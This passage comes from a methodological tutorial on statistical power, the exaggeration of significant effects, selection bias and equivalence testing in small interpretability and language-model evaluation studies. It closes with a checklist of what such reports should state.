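| Concepts | Power to detect a 3-point change | Smallest change detected with 80% power (points) |
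|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 10.0 |
| 20 | 25% | 6.6 |
| 50 | 55% | 4.0 |
| 90 | 80% | 3.0 |
| 500 | over 99% | 1.3 |

The standard deviation has to include trial noise. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, but each rate comes from 20 trials and is near 50%, the measured effects have a standard deviation of almost 19 points. The study then needs more than 300 concepts instead of 90.

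Researchers rarely know the standard deviation in advance, and estimates from small pilot studies are poor. In the invented table, the estimate is 3.46 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 7.0. Detecting a 3-point change would take 13 concepts if the estimate were exact, but the interval allows for anywhere from 7 to about 45.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend simulating the study before running it:

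1. Assume an average change, a spread and any other features that matter, such as skewness.
2. Generate thousands of artificial datasets of the planned size.
3. Run the planned test on each one.
4. Count the share that are significant in the right direction.
5. Repeat with other plausible assumptions.

A power calculation that uses a study's own result as the assumed change adds nothing to the p-value, because any result with a p-value near 0.05 appears to have a power of about 50%.

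#### Audits of published studies

Card and colleagues also estimated the power of published comparisons on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks. Only 46% of the comparisons had a predicted power of at least 80%. On MRPC, which has 1,725 test items, a new model would have to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 percentage points for a comparison to have 80% power, while the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points. These are estimates, because the researchers had to predict how often each pair of models would agree, and most of the papers reported no significance test to check the predictions against.

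Studies with human raters were smaller. Of 117 comparisons from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer. With three raters per item, the most common design, 100 items are typically enough to detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more.

The audit predates most work on steering vectors. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examine more recent work on finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour. They redrew the input data 100 times, reran the search each time, and got substantially different circuits. They also note that researchers seldom report how uncertain a circuit is. Their results are evidence of instability but don't measure statistical power, so they can't be compared directly with the 46%. Still, researchers who seldom report uncertainty are unlikely to be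 planning their sample sizes carefully.

### Why significant results are too large

Low power also distorts the significant results. Suppose the true average change is 1 point and the standard error is 2 points, as with 25 concepts and a standard deviation of 10 points. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 points from zero. Every significant estimate is therefore at least 3.9 times as large in magnitude as the true change, and some have the wrong sign.

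Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose calculating two quantities alongside power. One is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The other is the exaggeration ratio, the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. The table applies their method to a standard error of 2 points, assuming normally distributed estimates.

| True change (points) | Power | Average size of significant estimates (points) | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
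|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 4 | 52% | 5.5 | 1.4 | almost never |
| 5.6 | 80% | 6.3 | 1.1 | almost never |

The average significant estimate is almost the same for true changes anywhere from 1 to 4 points, so a reader who sees a significant rise of 5 points in such a study learns little about where in that range the true change lies.

A large sample can have the same problem if the true effect is small relative to the standard error. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for the other parents. The 8-point difference was significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant estimate would have a 19% chance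 of having the wrong sign and would exaggerate the size of the difference about eightfold on average.

The calculation needs a plausible effect size from outside the study. Earlier small studies are a poor source, because their effects were often published only if they were statistically significant, which tends to exaggerate them. A low-power simulation in *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) produced an exaggeration ratio of about 5. Someone who planned a new study from an estimate five times too large would use about a twenty-fifth of the concepts needed.

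The exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results. If researchers published every estimate, the estimates would be right on average, however small the studies. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, Gelman (2016) writes that he would not typically use these tools himself, because he doesn't want to summarise data by statistical significance. That is a good reason to publish estimates whatever their p-values, but the calculation is still useful to readers of a literature where significant results get most of the attention.

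### Choosing what worked

Researchers can create a similar bias within one study by choosing concepts, layers or strengths based on their results. Suppose someone decides that orchids and granite are "unresponsive" and drops them from the invented table. This turns a borderline result into a convincing one without any new data, because the remaining six concepts have an average effect of 4.5 points, a t interval of 2.0 to 7.0, and a sign-flip p-value of 0.031.

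Choosing the layer with the best result can make an ineffective intervention appear to work. Suppose an intervention has no effect at any of 20 layers, and the average change at each layer has a standard error of 2 points. If the layers' results are independent, the best layer will show a rise of 3.7 points on average, and there is a 40% chance that at least one layer will show a statistically significant rise. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, the best layer will still show an average rise of 2.6 points. The usual confidence interval for the best layer doesn't account for this selection, so *Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends that researchers who scan many components either correct for it or label their intervals as optimistic.

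Adding concepts until the result becomes significant is another form of selection. If a researcher tests after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 concepts and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* offers confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version is too wide for small studies. After 50 concepts, it would extend 69 percentage points on each side of an average difference in detection rates. A version that adapts to the observed variance is much narrower. In a comparison of two ways of compressing a small network, the difference was 0.033, with a margin of ±0.067 from the simple version and ±0.016 from the adaptive one. For most concept studies, fixing the number of concepts in advance is easier.

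#### Held-out concepts

The general remedy is to make the choices on one set of concepts and measure the effect on another. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, do this with probes that classify whether a piece of evidence bears on a particular causal question. Each test pair repeats the same evidence with two different questions, and the probe has to classify both correctly. Kong and Li fixed the layer and the probe's main setting in advance, trained the probes on a separate development set, and tested them on 49 new pairs. They bootstrapped by resampling whole pairs.

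The probes classified both prompts correctly in 18 to 21 of the 49 pairs, depending on the model. Holding out the pairs removes the bias from tuning, but 49 pairs are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for 21 out of 49 (43%) runs from roughly 29% to 58%.

Splitting a short list of concepts leaves few for the test. If researchers use four of eight concepts to choose a layer, the sign-flip test on the other four cannot give a p-value below 0.125. They could instead choose the layer on seven concepts, score the eighth at that layer, and repeat until each concept has been held out once. They could also tune on a separate list of concepts that they don't intend to report.

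### Words as a fixed set

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised what he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Experimenters would show people a short list of words, test whether an effect held across people, and then write as if it held across the whole language, even though their test didn't account for variation between words.

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) found through simulations that testing only across people, or only across words, could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. Clark's remedy, a statistic called min F′, combines the two tests. For two conditions, this amounts to adding the squared standard errors from the two tests.

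Suppose a study tests eight concepts on eight language models and finds an average change of 3.0 points, with a standard error of 1.22 across concepts and also 1.22 across models. Each t test gives a p-value of 0.044. The min F′ test combines the two standard errors into √(1.22² + 1.22²) = 1.73, which gives a p-value of about 0.1. Passing both t tests is therefore not enough to show that the change would hold for new concepts and new models together. But min F′ can also miss real effects. Forster and Dickinson found it very conservative when words differ little from each other, or when people differ little in how they respond to the treatment.

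Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, replied that many researchers had misunderstood the problem. According to Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides, they argued that Clark's criticism assumes experimenters draw separate random words for each condition. In practice, experimenters often match the words, or counterbalance them so that every word appears in both conditions. This greatly reduces the bias, and if they do it carefully, the test across people is enough.

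Counterbalancing in psychology, like pairing in studies of concepts, removes baseline differences between items, but words can still differ in how much they respond to the treatment. The reply to Clark works well when an effect is nearly the same for every word, but his criticism still applies to any claim about concepts in general when effects vary as much as they do in the invented table.

#### From one model to others

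Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, raises the corresponding question about models. He distinguishes research that describes a single case from research that seeks general laws, and argues that interpretability research mostly seeks general laws without a clear idea of what would make a sample of models representative.

He also points out that a finding can generalize in one respect and not in another. He studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of the Pythia model with nine random seeds each. The heads emerged at about the same point in training across seeds and sizes, but their positions in the network varied much more. Their behaviour was very consistent across ten stories, so the choice of text mattered little for this mechanism.

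A claim that steering works 3 points better at one layer than at another is a claim about position. Trott's results suggest testing such a claim in a second model before treating the layer number as a general finding. The results are for one simple kind of attention head, so they don't show that the claim would fail in another model.

### A result on the borderline

*The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) shows how a small change can look different under two reasonable procedures. The researchers tested coding agents on 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In one condition, the agent started work directly. In the other, it first went through a planning stage in which it could not see the problem description. The researchers ran each task six times per condition and averaged those runs before taking differences.

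Planning lowered the success rate by 8.3 percentage points with the larger of two token budgets. The 95% bootstrap interval, −15.8 to −0.8, excludes zero, but the sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.056. Zhang and colleagues report both and call the result sensitive to the choice of procedure.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from ties. With six runs per condition, every difference is a multiple of one sixth, so many sign patterns give exactly the observed total. Based on the interval's width, leaving out the ties would lower the p-value to about 0.04. The percentile interval is also slightly too short with 40 tasks, but the corresponding t interval would still exclude zero.

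Both procedures are consistent with a penalty of anywhere from almost nothing to about 16 points, and that range is a better summary of the result than either 0.056 or −0.8 alone. It would be a mistake to conclude from 0.056 that planning did no harm, or from −0.8 that it did.

The choice of tasks is a more serious worry than the p-value. The researchers ran direct execution three times on each of 160 candidate tasks and kept only tasks that it solved at least once. This excluded 90 tasks, including any that an agent could solve only with planning, so the sample probably favours direct execution. Also, 35 of the 40 tasks come from one software project, Django. These problems affect the study's main result less, because it compares the penalty between budgets on the same tasks. The penalty shrank by 15.0 points with the larger budget (interval 4.2 to 25.8, sign-flip p-value 0.013).

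### Showing that a change is negligible

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that there was no effect. If the concept "karma" is left out of the invented table, the interval is −0.5 to 5.1 points. That is consistent with no change, but also with a rise of 5 points, which is larger than the average change across all eight concepts. A study with few concepts will usually produce an interval that includes zero, whether or not the intervention works.

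To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest change they would regard as negligible, which they should set before seeing the data. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true change above the margin and one to rule out a true change below the negative of the margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between these two limits.

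Zhang and colleagues compared direct execution with a planning stage that could see the problem, using an equivalence margin of ±10 points. With the smaller budget, and with one missing run counted as a failure, planning was 10.0 points worse (95% interval −20.4 to 0.0). The tests showed neither a significant difference (sign-flip p = 0.099) nor equivalence within the margin (p = 0.50). The estimate lay exactly on the edge of the margin, so the data gave no reason to think the true difference was inside it rather than outside.

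Showing equivalence takes at least as much data as finding a difference. If effects have a standard deviation of 10 points across concepts and the true average change is zero, a study needs nearly 100 concepts for an 80% chance of showing that the change is within ±3 points. With ten concepts, the narrowest margin that gives the same chance is about ±10 points.

### When a small study is enough

Small studies can still detect large effects. If an intervention changes detection by an average of 30 points, and the effects have a standard deviation of 10 points across concepts, five or six concepts are enough to show it. Early in work on a new method, researchers often look for effects of that size, and testing 500 concepts to find one would be a waste.

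Concepts can also take a lot of work to tune and check. Kong and Li had two reviewers independently label all 98 prompts in their 49 test pairs. A researcher with a fixed budget may reasonably prefer a few well-made concepts to many careless ones, since a badly made concept adds noise and perhaps bias.

Some claims don't require a sample of concepts. One concept, with many trials and proper controls, is enough to show that a model can detect an injected concept. A claim about a fixed list also has no noise from sampling concepts, so the narrower interval, 1.8 to 4.2, applies if the claim covers only the eight invented words.

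This defence is weak because claims about the tested concepts usually become more general. A paper that tests eight words and concludes that "layer B is better for detecting concepts" needs the wider interval, 0.10 to 5.90. Naming the tested set wherever the result is stated, including in the abstract, avoids this problem.

Small studies can also be pooled. Ten studies of ten concepts each could be as informative as one study of 100, if they use different concepts and comparable methods. This requires published per-concept scores from all ten studies, including any that found no difference.

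### What a report should state

A reader can judge a small paired comparison if the report gives:

- how the researchers chose the concepts, which ones they dropped and why, and whether the claim covers only this list or a wider population
- the number of concepts, the number of trials per concept under each condition, and the unit of analysis
- each concept's score under both conditions
- the average difference, its interval, and the procedure that produced the interval
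- which layers, strengths and prompts the researchers tried, and which data they used to choose among them
- whether they fixed the number of concepts in advance
- the smallest average change that the study had an 80% chance of detecting, and the equivalence margin if the claim is that nothing changed
- the exact prompts and the rule for scoring answers

The scoring rule can matter more than everything else on the list. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five models to reason before answering multiple-choice questions, but scored only the first character of each response. Four of the five scored below chance. Changing only the scoring method raised average accuracy by 61 to 67 percentage points. If one condition in a paired comparison makes a model more verbose, a rule like this could produce a difference on every concept and a narrow confidence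 interval.

The main result from the invented table fits in a few lines: "On eight hand-picked words, the detection rate was 3.0 points higher at layer B than at layer A (95% t interval for similar words, 0.1 to 5.9; sign-flip p = 0.06). The rate was higher at layer B for six words and lower for two. For these eight words alone, the interval is 1.8 to 4.2."
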